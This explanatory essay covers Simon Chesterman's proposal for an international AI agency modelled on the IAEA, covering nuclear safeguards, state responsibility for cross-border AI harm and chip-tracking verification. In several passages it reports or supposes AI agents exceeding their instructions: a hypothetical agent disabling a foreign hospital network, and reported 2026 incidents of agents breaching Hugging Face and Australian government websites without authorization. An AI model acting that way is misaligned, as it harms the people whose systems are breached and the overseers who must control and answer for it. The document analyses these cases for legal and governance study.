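# Chesterman's "Weapons of Mass Disruption" and the case for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

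## The 2021 paper and the nuclear agency it takes as its model

The International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) is a hypothetical organization that would uphold a few worldwide bans on dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence. Simon Chesterman, an international lawyer and then dean of law at the National University of Singapore, outlined it in 2021. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has spread peaceful nuclear technology and checked that states do not divert it to weapons. He was concerned about AI systems that do serious harm across a border, or that nobody can link to a particular country.

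Chesterman first presented the idea in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) at the annual conference of the Cambridge International Law Journal that March. A working paper followed in April, and the journal then published the article in its tenth volume, at pages 181 to 203 according to a notice on the law blog barnoldlaw (*AI Regulation*, 2023). Much of the material comes from his book *We, the Robots?*, which argues that existing state institutions can regulate most applications of AI. The proposed agency would deal with part of what those institutions cannot handle alone.

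Chesterman argues that industry should develop the standards developers use to manage ordinary risks. He would have a global agency police a few red lines, which are activities to prohibit everywhere rather than risks to manage. States would handle enforcement, because they have the public authority to compel compliance.

Chesterman would have industry act first because technical standards and best practice change faster than anyone can write laws. But he doubts that researchers could enforce prohibitions on one another. The usual precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene-splicing, where more than a hundred biologists agreed to match each experiment's containment to its estimated risk and to postpone any they could not contain. Almost all of them worked at public institutions, and a single meeting could hold most of the world's leading researchers in the field. AI research in 2021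 was too scattered and too competitive for a similar agreement. Chesterman expected voluntary rules to regulate only part of the field, and he thought company ethics boards had at times served marketing more than management. Google launched an outside advisory council in March 2019 and shut it less than two weeks later.

Chesterman would leave most regulation within each state to legislatures, government agencies and courts. He also proposes an "AI Ombudsperson", an independent official who would look into harms that no existing body covers. He considers comprehensive global regulation of AI "unrealistic and probably undesirable", so he keeps the international agency's remit narrow.

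### From the 1946 plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

An earlier plan for international control of atomic energy was far more ambitious than the IAEA, but it failed. The United Nations General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to recommend how to eliminate atomic weapons while letting every nation benefit from peaceful uses of atomic energy. Five months later, a proposal that historians know as the Baruch Plan would have given a new international organization exclusive control of every aspect of atomic power, from owning the raw materials to running the power stations. Chesterman attributes the proposal to the United States, Britain and Canada. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan.

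In December 1953, after the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons of their own, President Dwight Eisenhower presented a different idea to the United Nations in the speech now known as "Atoms for Peace". Instead of gathering nuclear materials and expertise into one body, as the 1946 plan would have done, he proposed to spread them widely and ask the states that received them to stop seeking the bomb. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, he had in mind a kind of bank from which states could borrow fissile material for peaceful purposes, but only a few states wanted to take part. The whole nuclear regime is still based on the bargain behind the speech, under which states get access to peaceful technology and in return renounce weapons and accept checks.

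The Soviet Union was slow to accept the plan, and the American senator Joseph McCarthy was still calling it "insane" in February 1957. But governments badly wanted the technology. Some 1,500 delegates from 38 countries attended a conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva in 1955, and a second conference in 1958 was nearly twice as large. The IAEA's Statute came into force in July 1957. It commits the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure that this work furthers no military purpose. Electricity "too cheap to meter" never arrived, and technology transfer achieved more in medicine and agriculture than in power generation.

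States did not generally renounce the bomb until the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, which undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" toward disarmament. Every other party forgoes nuclear weapons and, under Article III, must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five nuclear-weapon states open only selected facilities to inspection, under voluntary agreements, and that India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards on particular items.

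The nuclear regime won its wide membership by leaving the most heavily armed states nearly unchecked. Chesterman quotes the IAEA's own history, which describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. He still counts the arrangement in the model's favour. Its founders were open about the politics. States without the bomb got technology, and states with it were assured that they would keep their military advantage, at least until some unspecified date.

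### How the IAEA works

The IAEA's Statute is based on the sovereign equality of its members, all of whom sit in a General Conference that meets once a year. But the Board of Governors, a smaller group of member states that meets five times a year, has most of the control. It oversees operations, appoints the head of the agency and judges whether states have complied with the Statute. Few intergovernmental organizations give so much power to a subset of their members, and Chesterman thinks the IAEA has worked better as a result. He also notes that the early governors were often heads of national nuclear agencies and enthusiastic advocates of nuclear power, while their successors have been diplomats with more interest in non-proliferation and budgets.

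The agency's legal powers are modest. It can issue non-binding safety standards, which states use when writing their own nuclear laws. It can inspect and report, but it cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. For enforcement, it ultimately depends on the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force. The Council has in turn drawn on IAEA expertise over North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

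The IAEA is also small. Chesterman put its budget at US$700 million and its staff at around 2,500, less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department. The staff figure still holds, as the IAEA now counts about 2,560. The budget figure is harder to check because two totals are in use. In the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the regular budget for 2026, which the 180 member states fund through assessed contributions, is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. A larger total of €758.9 million also includes technical cooperation projects and €187.6 million of planned work for which the agency had yet to find funds. Chesterman's figure was probably of this broader kind.

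Even the smaller sum has been hard to collect. Members kept the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in cash terms, refusing an inflation adjustment that would have added €51 million over two years, and in May 2026 the EU warned that repeated budgets of this kind amount to real cuts. A month later the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their contributions for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* statement (2026). The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to an opinion piece reposted by nuclear-news as *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The only sanction is the loss of voting rights once a member is more than two years in arrears. Chesterman names the same two countries as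 the most technologically advanced in AI, so an agency with the IAEA's system of dues could expect to depend for money on the states it most needed to restrain.

### Safeguards and the significant quantity

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a plant first records the nuclear material it holds, receives and ships, and inspectors compare those records with what they find on site. Inspectors count and measure the material, take samples for analysis, check that seals are intact and review surveillance recordings.

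The IAEA measures how much missing material matters with a unit called the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. This is the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 125 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent. The figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not the same as critical masses.

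An imaginary plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60, so its books should show 80 at the end. If inspectors can find only 72, the missing 8 kilograms are one significant quantity. The shortfall might be a measurement error, but the agency aims to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much from the plant, and here it could not. The operator might also remove the 8 kilograms gradually, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site for the length of an inspection. The glossary covers all of these methods, and the inspection goals address both sudden and gradual removal.

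Inspectors have to consider time as well as quantity. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Pure oxides would take one to three weeks, material still inside spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates help determine how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion. The target is one month for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran after attacks on its nuclear sites had interrupted inspections. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) had still not been able to verify 440 kilograms of such uranium there.

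A state's declarations can be accurate and still omit secret facilities, so in 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as accurate. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement by which a state grants the agency extra legal authority. The IAEA now does a very large amount of work for an organization of its size. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. All of its methods depend on a physical substance that someone can weigh, sample or put under seal.

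### Chernobyl, and the reasons for the comparison

Safety was at first a secondary task for the agency, and the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 showed how little its voluntary standards achieved. The Soviet authorities were slow to raise the alarm. A review group later recommended better exchange of information, more safety standards and a greater capacity to carry out evaluations. Governments acted quickly on the first of these, concluding two treaties in Vienna that September. The first requires a state to notify the IAEA or the affected countries when an accident within its jurisdiction is likely to release radioactive material that could affect safety abroad. It was in force by the end of October. The second covers assistance after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency. Conventions on nuclear safety and on spent fuel and radioactive waste followed in the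 1990s and made some of the earlier advice binding. The IAEA had existed for almost thirty years when the accident happened, which is evidence that having an agency is not enough to make states accept such duties, though it gave them an existing body to assign the duties to once they were alarmed enough to accept them.

Chesterman gives three reasons why this history is relevant to AI. One is that nuclear technology had enormous potential for both good and ill, and people have mostly used it well. He writes that observers in the worst years of the Cold War would have been surprised to learn that no state had used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945 and that only a handful possessed one. This is more a reason for hope than an argument for any particular institution, since he credits the outcome to the choices of states as well as to the regime that verified them.

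Another reason is the IAEA's bargain, which combined sharing the benefits of nuclear technology with a mechanism for checking its use. In Chesterman's view, this raised trust between the superpowers and between states with and without the bomb. When he wrote, he judged the most dangerous forms of AI to be beyond most states, though he did not expect that to last for autonomous weapons. The founders of the nuclear regime had likewise negotiated while a few countries held a lead that they knew was temporary.

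His remaining reason is that scientists in both fields have been prominent in calling for international regulation. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, saw the dangers of the work and thought that trying to stop the basic knowledge from spreading was like hoping the Earth would stop circling the Sun. AI researchers, more than governments, drove the many sets of AI principles that appeared in the years before the paper. Chesterman thinks an institution is still needed alongside their support. On his reading, the non-proliferation regime needed both good norms and someone to check that states kept to them.

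## What existing law asks of states when AI causes harm abroad

To make the case for an international agency, Chesterman has to show that neither the AI industry nor existing international law can contain the most serious cross-border harms.

### Asilomar and the limits of self-regulation

American scientists called for a moratorium on gene-splicing because nobody knew how dangerous it was. The Asilomar conference of 1975 set guidelines for resuming the work, and experiments restarted soon afterwards. Many countries then turned the guidelines into laws or funding conditions. Almost all the biologists worked at public institutions, so anyone who ignored the guidelines risked losing a grant or breaking the law. Asilomar was therefore pure self-regulation only briefly, and government backing probably helps explain its success.

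In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, drafted its Asilomar AI Principles at the same conference centre. Like the 1975 guidelines, the principles match controls to expected impact, and effectively prohibit AI that is undirected or uncontainable. Chesterman counts them among dozens of such documents, which researchers have noticed but need not obey. Rules that bind only some researchers may also push the work to other countries, as the 2001 American restrictions on stem cell research did.

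Chesterman still sees a use for industry standards. The Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of vehicle automation, for example, give manufacturers and regulators a common meaning for "autonomous". Courts can also consult standards when deciding whether a company behaved reasonably. Informal contact between scientists can expose cheating too, as it did with the Russian and South African biological weapons programmes. But the AI field is too scattered for such contact to reach everyone, and he compares the part that would stay unregulated to the dark web.

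Chesterman compares some company ethics boards to greenwashing, in which a firm advertises its environmental values without committing to any particular standard. Sincere standards carry a different risk, regulatory capture, in which regulators come to identify with the aims and problems of the industry they oversee and can no longer act independently. Officials and judges are also open to capture. The early IAEA governors' enthusiasm for nuclear power suggests that an international agency would need protection from it too. He would guarantee regulators' independence, make it harder for anyone to restrict the information they receive, and regulate at several levels, including a global one.

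### A disabled hospital and three tests of the law

Chesterman judges international law by whether states agree on the rules, whether conduct is attributable to a state or another international actor, and whether breaches have adequate consequences. In a hypothetical case for applying these tests, a private firm in state A runs an AI agent, a system that takes actions on computers without step-by-step human direction. The agent goes beyond its instructions and disables a hospital network in state B, and patients are harmed.

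State A, like any state, may generally do anything it has not accepted a rule against, either in a treaty or through custom, which is general practice that states accept as law. This is the Lotus principle, named after a French steamer that collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected that no rule gave Turkey jurisdiction. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), held that Turkey could prosecute unless a rule forbade it, and France could not show that one did.

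No treaty forbids A to let private firms run AI agents, so B has to rely on customary international law. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The ICJ did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court reasoned that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

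Due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its jurisdiction do not harm other states, comes from such cases. Reasonable care depends on the activity, the scientific knowledge of the time and the state's capabilities. On Chesterman's reading, a state that has taken this care is not responsible for accidents, or even for the malicious acts of rogue actors. It only has to notify the states that may be harmed, and he points out that a warning may not be enough to avert a catastrophe. If A had made its firms test and supervise their agents, and had told B as soon as it learned of the failure, A would not have broken any rule.

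Some treaties are stricter. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state is "absolutely liable" for damage that a space object launched from its territory causes on the surface of the Earth. The victim must prove the damage and its cause, but not carelessness. If states had adopted a similar rule for AI, A would owe B compensation even if it had supervised the firm well. They have not, so B must show that A failed to exercise due diligence.

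B must also identify something that A itself did or failed to do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spent half a century on this problem before completing its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. It succeeded by setting aside the contentious question of what states must not do. The articles settle only when conduct counts as a state's own and what follows from a breach. Lawyers now accept them as a statement of customary international law. Article 5 makes a state responsible for bodies that are not state organs but that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company running a prison. Under article 7, the conduct of state organs and these bodies still counts as the state's own when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, though how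 much control is required is unclear.

None of these articles covers the firm in A, which was running its own business without A's instruction or control. Chesterman also doubts that a test of direction and control suits a truly autonomous system. The attack on the hospital is therefore not attributable to A. But any failure by A's regulators to take due care is, and B must base its claim on that failure. B must also find out where the agent came from, which is the practical problem behind Chesterman's proposal to make traceability a red line.

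If B proves its case, A must end the breach and repair the harm, but B has few ways to compel it. An international court can hear the claim only if A has consented to its jurisdiction. B may take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations toward A until A complies, but a small state may hesitate to do this to a large one. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions only over a threat to international peace, and *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post by the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that geopolitical divisions often paralyse the Council.

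Chesterman calls this weakness of international law "a feature, not a bug". Domestic law has a sovereign above its subjects, while international law operates among notionally equal states that choose most of their own obligations. Stricter laws and stronger institutions would therefore attract fewer states. The Space Liability Convention is an exception, because both superpowers accepted strict liability under it. But few states could launch anything in 1972, and a fallen satellite is usually easier to trace than software. Chesterman's own proposal faces the same trade-off, since an agency with real power over AI might struggle to attract the states it most needed.

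### If a government agency runs the agent

Suppose instead that A's intelligence service runs the same agent. The service is an organ of the state, so its conduct is A's own under article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Chesterman reaches the same result through article 5, which strictly applies to a contractor exercising governmental authority. A also cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted outside its instructions. Chesterman reads article 7 as covering an AI system that goes beyond its intended protocols, and he notes that an "entity" need not be a legal person. One could also treat the agent as a tool, and A's act as the decision to use it. The Partnership on AI states in a Just Security post that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. This is too broad, because it holds for the private firm but not for the intelligence service.

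B also no longer has to prove that A supervised somebody else badly, because it can accuse A itself of violating B's sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, gives two grounds for this: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping inherently governmental functions. Disabling a hospital network might satisfy either ground, and the second more easily if the hospital is public.

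But nobody in A meant to harm the hospital. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem asks whether breaching that obligation requires intent or some other mental element. The Articles on State Responsibility do not answer this, because under them any such requirement depends on the rule breached. Britain has also disputed that sovereignty is a separate rule. If B alleged an unlawful use of force instead, it would face the problems of intention and causation that Buchan discusses in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (2026). If B established a breach, A would owe full reparation without any inquiry into due diligence, but collecting it would be as hard as before.

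### How far due diligence reaches

In the private firm's case, A's responsibility depends almost entirely on how much care A had to take. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, start from the same judgments as Chesterman but derive heavier duties. They agree with him that a state need only do what is reasonable within its means. But they expect every state to acquire at least minimal government machinery for this, and they call for impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation.

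Coco and Dias separate two duties that Chesterman treats together. The *Corfu Channel* duty concerns acts contrary to another state's rights, and it applies when the host state knew or should have known of them. Coco and Dias argue that a state should expect AI to fail in situations it was not trained for. In their example, a state that lets its companies use facial recognition on foreign ethnic groups the software never learned to recognize should have foreseen the harm. By the same reasoning, state A could not easily claim that the agent's behaviour was a surprise. Van Benthem's post in EJIL: Talk! lists several incidents from 2026, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools. Still, a state can know that agents sometimes misbehave without knowing that a particular agent is dangerous, and Albania's liability concerned a particular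 minefield off its own coast.

States' other duty, the no-harm principle, also covers lawful activities, and a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger it. "Significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Even a small chance of disaster counts, and a state must take more care as the possible harm grows. In the *Trail Smelter* case, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. The International Law Commission limited its articles on transboundary harm to physical effects, but Coco and Dias argue that practice elsewhere has included lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. Injury to hospital patients is a clearer case of harm than any of these.

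The two readings differ most over what a careful state owes after an accident. Chesterman thinks it only has to notify. Coco and Dias think the no-harm principle also requires redress, so a state breaches it by failing to compensate the victim once harm has occurred. Applied in full, this would bring AI close to the rule for satellites, but they limit the principle to what is feasible. The compensation claim is the least secure part of their account because they support it with academic work on cyberattacks by Rebecca Crootof and Beatrice Walton, not a court judgment. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that compensation and liability for cross-border AI harm are still underdeveloped in both theory and institutions.

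Human rights law also requires states to protect people from foreseeable violations by private companies. Coco and Dias argue that a state cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse, because it already knows that AI is unpredictable. But this duty may not protect B's patients, because A owes it mainly to people within its own jurisdiction, and whether it extends to people abroad is debatable.

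International courts have since made due diligence harder to evade. According to a post on a Columbia Law School blog, the ICJ and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea both treat it as an objective standard in environmental cases, which limits a state's freedom to decide for itself what the duty requires. The courts' assessment takes in scientific and technological information, the risk of harm, and international rules and standards. If courts applied the same approach to AI, standards too weak to restrain companies directly could help define what a diligent government must make them do. Most international rules are also general enough to cover new technologies, according to an analysis in Just Security. If so, the lack of an AI treaty leaves states with less freedom than the Lotus principle might suggest.

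For hospitals, the closest support comes from the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that includes Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, more than 100 leaders in the field signed each of the group's statements, which cover subjects including cyber operations against health care. Under Just Security's *Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, which deals with ransomware, states would have to take feasible measures against harm from their territory even when criminals act alone. Scholars' signatures do not make the statement law, and a stray AI agent differs from a criminal gang, but A's duty to take feasible measures would be much the same. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology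 executives' warnings about AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it.

Existing duties therefore probably reach further than Chesterman allows, at least on prevention. His doubts about enforcement are harder to answer, and an incident in June 2026 also showed a weakness in the duty to notify. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized because its models had gained unauthorized access to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the models broke into a Medicare data portal but did not reach individuals' medical records. Australian officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened.

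A duty on states to notify one another is little use while only a company knows what has happened, so a diligent home state would first have to make its companies report such failures. Australia's response concentrated on the company and on domestic law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI would "face legal consequences" (Combs, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*, 2026). Australian laws planned from 2027 may require AI companies to report security breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database*, 2026).

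### Why he did not choose an existing body

Several international bodies already dealt with AI or the internet when Chesterman wrote, and giving one of them the job would have been simpler than founding another. The lawyer Jacob Turner had suggested an analogy with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organization in California. Governments, companies and technical experts all take part in ICANN, which keeps it from depending too closely on one state or having to wait for a group of states to agree on the least demanding rule. But ICANN coordinates the internet's domain name system and resolves disputes about it, whereas Chesterman wanted a body that could uphold prohibitions.

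The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a 2018 plan by Canada and France for an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its working groups covered subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. The partnership emphasized human rights and had its secretariat at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Chesterman took this as a sign that members wanted to exclude China. The United States at first refused to join because of the possible effect on business, then reversed its decision, citing the need to check China's approach to AI. Chesterman feared that the partnership would help divide the world into rival systems of AI governance, and a red line set without China would be of little use to him.

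The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865 to deal with telegraphs, is now a UN agency with the broad membership that the partnership lacked. Chesterman thought it could be a useful place to negotiate norms. But earlier proposals to give it more control over the internet had alarmed people who feared restrictions on the free flow of information, and he expected a similar reaction if it took an operational role in AI. He accepted that states often start with a modest organization and build on it later, but objected that these proposals offered neither strong enough rules nor worldwide membership.

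### What he leaves to national institutions

Chesterman trusts the ordinary branches of government with most AI regulation, though he sees limits in each. Legislatures have democratic legitimacy and can make rules that apply to everyone, but they act slowly and their mistakes are hard to undo. Where the risks are still uncertain, he thinks a state may reasonably prefer "masterly inactivity". Executive agencies can issue guidance and intervene before anything goes wrong, but they struggle to match private companies' expertise, and the more freedom they have, the harder it is to hold them to account.

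Courts can adapt old law to new facts, but they must wait for a case, and the technology may be obsolete before the appeals end. Chesterman thinks they can mostly cope, provided someone can attribute an AI system's conduct to an existing legal person and produce the evidence. More recent writing suggests that this condition is hard to meet. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Both concerns matter to the hospital in B because, if A is not responsible under international law, a claim against the firm may be the hospital's only route to compensation.

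Chesterman's AI Ombudsperson would handle what these institutions miss. Ombudsman offices began in Scandinavia, and more than 120 countries have one that belongs to the International Ombudsman Institute. His version would be independent of government and industry. It could open inquiries without waiting for a complaint, because people may not know that an AI system has harmed them. It could also demand documents, including privileged ones, and publish its findings. Its recommendations would not be binding, but a legislature or other body that rejected one should have to give reasons. Much of its work would be referring cases to the right agency or court.

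An ombudsperson in B could investigate why the hospital had no backup and recommend that every hospital install one. But the firm's records and engineers are in A, where B's ombudsperson has no power to demand the records or question the engineers.

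## The proposed agency, and whether the nuclear comparison holds

Chesterman intended the IAIA he proposed in 2021 for cases like the hospital's. He sketches it in a few pages and models its bargain to attract members, its limited set of tasks and its governing structure on the IAEA's. He says little about how inspectors would check an AI system, and most later argument about the nuclear comparison concerns that gap.

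### The bargain

Less advanced states would get access to useful AI in return for accepting limits on dangerous kinds. Chesterman sees a parallel to Atoms for Peace in the "AI for Good" conferences that the International Telecommunication Union has held since 2017, which present AI as central to the UN's development goals. The leading states would have a different motive. Those with the best autonomous weapons may realize that a world full of such weapons would be deeply unstable. If leading states came close to building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, they could not expect to keep the technology secret for long.

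Chesterman accepts that powerful states would want privileges, and he cites smallpox as a precedent for granting them. After smallpox was eradicated in 1980, governments destroyed all known stocks of the virus except two, which the United States and Russia (then part of the Soviet Union) kept. Officially, this was because the World Health Organization's two reference laboratories in those countries had the highest security, but unofficially it was a concession to Cold War politics. Other states accepted an unequal rule because it made everyone safer, but they lost almost nothing by giving up smallpox, whereas a state that gave up advanced AI might lose income and military power.

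Eisenhower could offer nuclear technology because his government controlled it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that private companies now build the leading AI models, make the chips and run the data centres. They cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which they say is less than major laboratories spend in a week. Governments also mostly lack the expertise and legal authority to make companies disclose training data or test results. A government that signed Chesterman's bargain would therefore be promising technology it does not own and limits it could not easily check.

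The leading states may see no reason to accept the bargain. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. Many poorer states do want the access to computing and data that the bargain offers, and put it ahead of making their own rules. But they already seek it directly from the United States or China.

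Governments have more control over hardware. *How to Catch a GPU*, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) wrote for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, analyses a regime whose members would normally refuse to let AI chips leave the system of controls. Access to chips could then serve as an inducement, as access to reactors did in the 1950s. It would give a state without chip factories a reason to join, but would do little to persuade the two states that matter most.

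### Weapons and uncontrollable AI

Chesterman's main red line is the weaponization of AI. In the narrow sense this means lethal weapons without "meaningful human control", and in the broad sense it means AI with a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable.

On weapons, Chesterman answers the doubt that states would ever give up a military advantage by arguing that they have already done so with chemical, biological and blinding weapons, and that armies accept limits when their opponents face the same ones. The biological case is a poor precedent, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and that Western governments learned its scale from defectors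 because the convention has no inspectors. This also weakens the smallpox precedent, since one of the two states allowed to keep the virus was stockpiling it as a weapon.

Treaty talks on autonomous weapons had not produced a commitment to binding rules by late 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to open negotiations at a UN-backed conference in Geneva that November. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block a text.

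Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text. Chesterman saw no reason why a ban should be unattainable if it was reciprocal. The majority could now write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not meet his condition without the main military powers.

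Chesterman thought the broad meaning of weaponization was more open to debate. In 2021 he saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable AI, though he pointed out that computer viruses had often got out of control. At most, he expected states to agree on the principle of human control and periodically review progress towards general AI and whether research needed limits. He did not say how often, but the Biological Weapons Convention holds review conferences every five years, and on that timetable an agency founded in 2021 would have held its first review in 2026.

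### Traceability and emergencies

Chesterman's other red line would require states to prevent the deployment of any AI system that can't be traced to a legal person who owns, operates or made it. He considers an aircraft's transponder, which identifies it in flight, a more important model for this than the flight recorder, which helps investigators explain a crash. An AI system could identify itself when it acts, or carry a digital signature in its code that would be illegal to remove. The European Union already requires high-frequency trading algorithms to identify themselves.

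Chesterman rejects a general register of AI systems. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers of the systems they use in 2020, but a worldwide version might have to include every computer program. The IAEA's experience is also discouraging. States resisted a proposed database of nuclear materials because it might reveal commercial information, or make them responsible if terrorists used material that came from them.

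If the agent that disabled the hospital had carried a signature, B would have known which firm to pursue. A criminal would remove the signature, so Chesterman wants investigators who can find the people behind a "rogue" system by other means, a task he calls "challenging — perhaps impossible". The agency proposed in 2021 would help by collecting and sharing information about such systems. The model for this is the database of nuclear material outside regulatory control that the IAEA set up in 1995.

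The agency could also develop safety standards that prioritize human control and transparency. It would receive warnings of emergencies that threatened other countries and help coordinate the response. Chesterman doubts that governments would give such warnings quickly, especially if they thought nobody would identify them as the source of the emergency. Being able to trace emergencies to their source would make warnings more likely, because a government that expects others to find out has less to gain from silence. If states have not accepted a duty to notify before the first true AI emergency, he expects them to accept one soon after it.

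### Chips in place of plutonium

The best-known case against the nuclear model concerns verification. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software, has countless ordinary uses, and spreads further whenever a developer publishes a model openly. They prefer an approach like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, alongside an international body that gathers evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

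But training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in large data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the largest site in operation had 946 megawatts of power capacity for computing. Koopmanschap and Barten add that very few companies can supply the chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. An agency could in principle track every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

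Several recent proposals adapt the IAEA's methods to this hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts the agency's test of whether declarations are correct and complete, and develops six layers of verification from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would gather AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could see what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off. Its drafters expect large data centres to be easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are.

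A chip in a declared site can still run a forbidden job, so inspectors would have to check its use as well as its location. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the results match. If doubt remained, inspectors could cut the power. Finding undeclared chips would be harder. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but it had identified which buildings housed the chips for only 15 per cent. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

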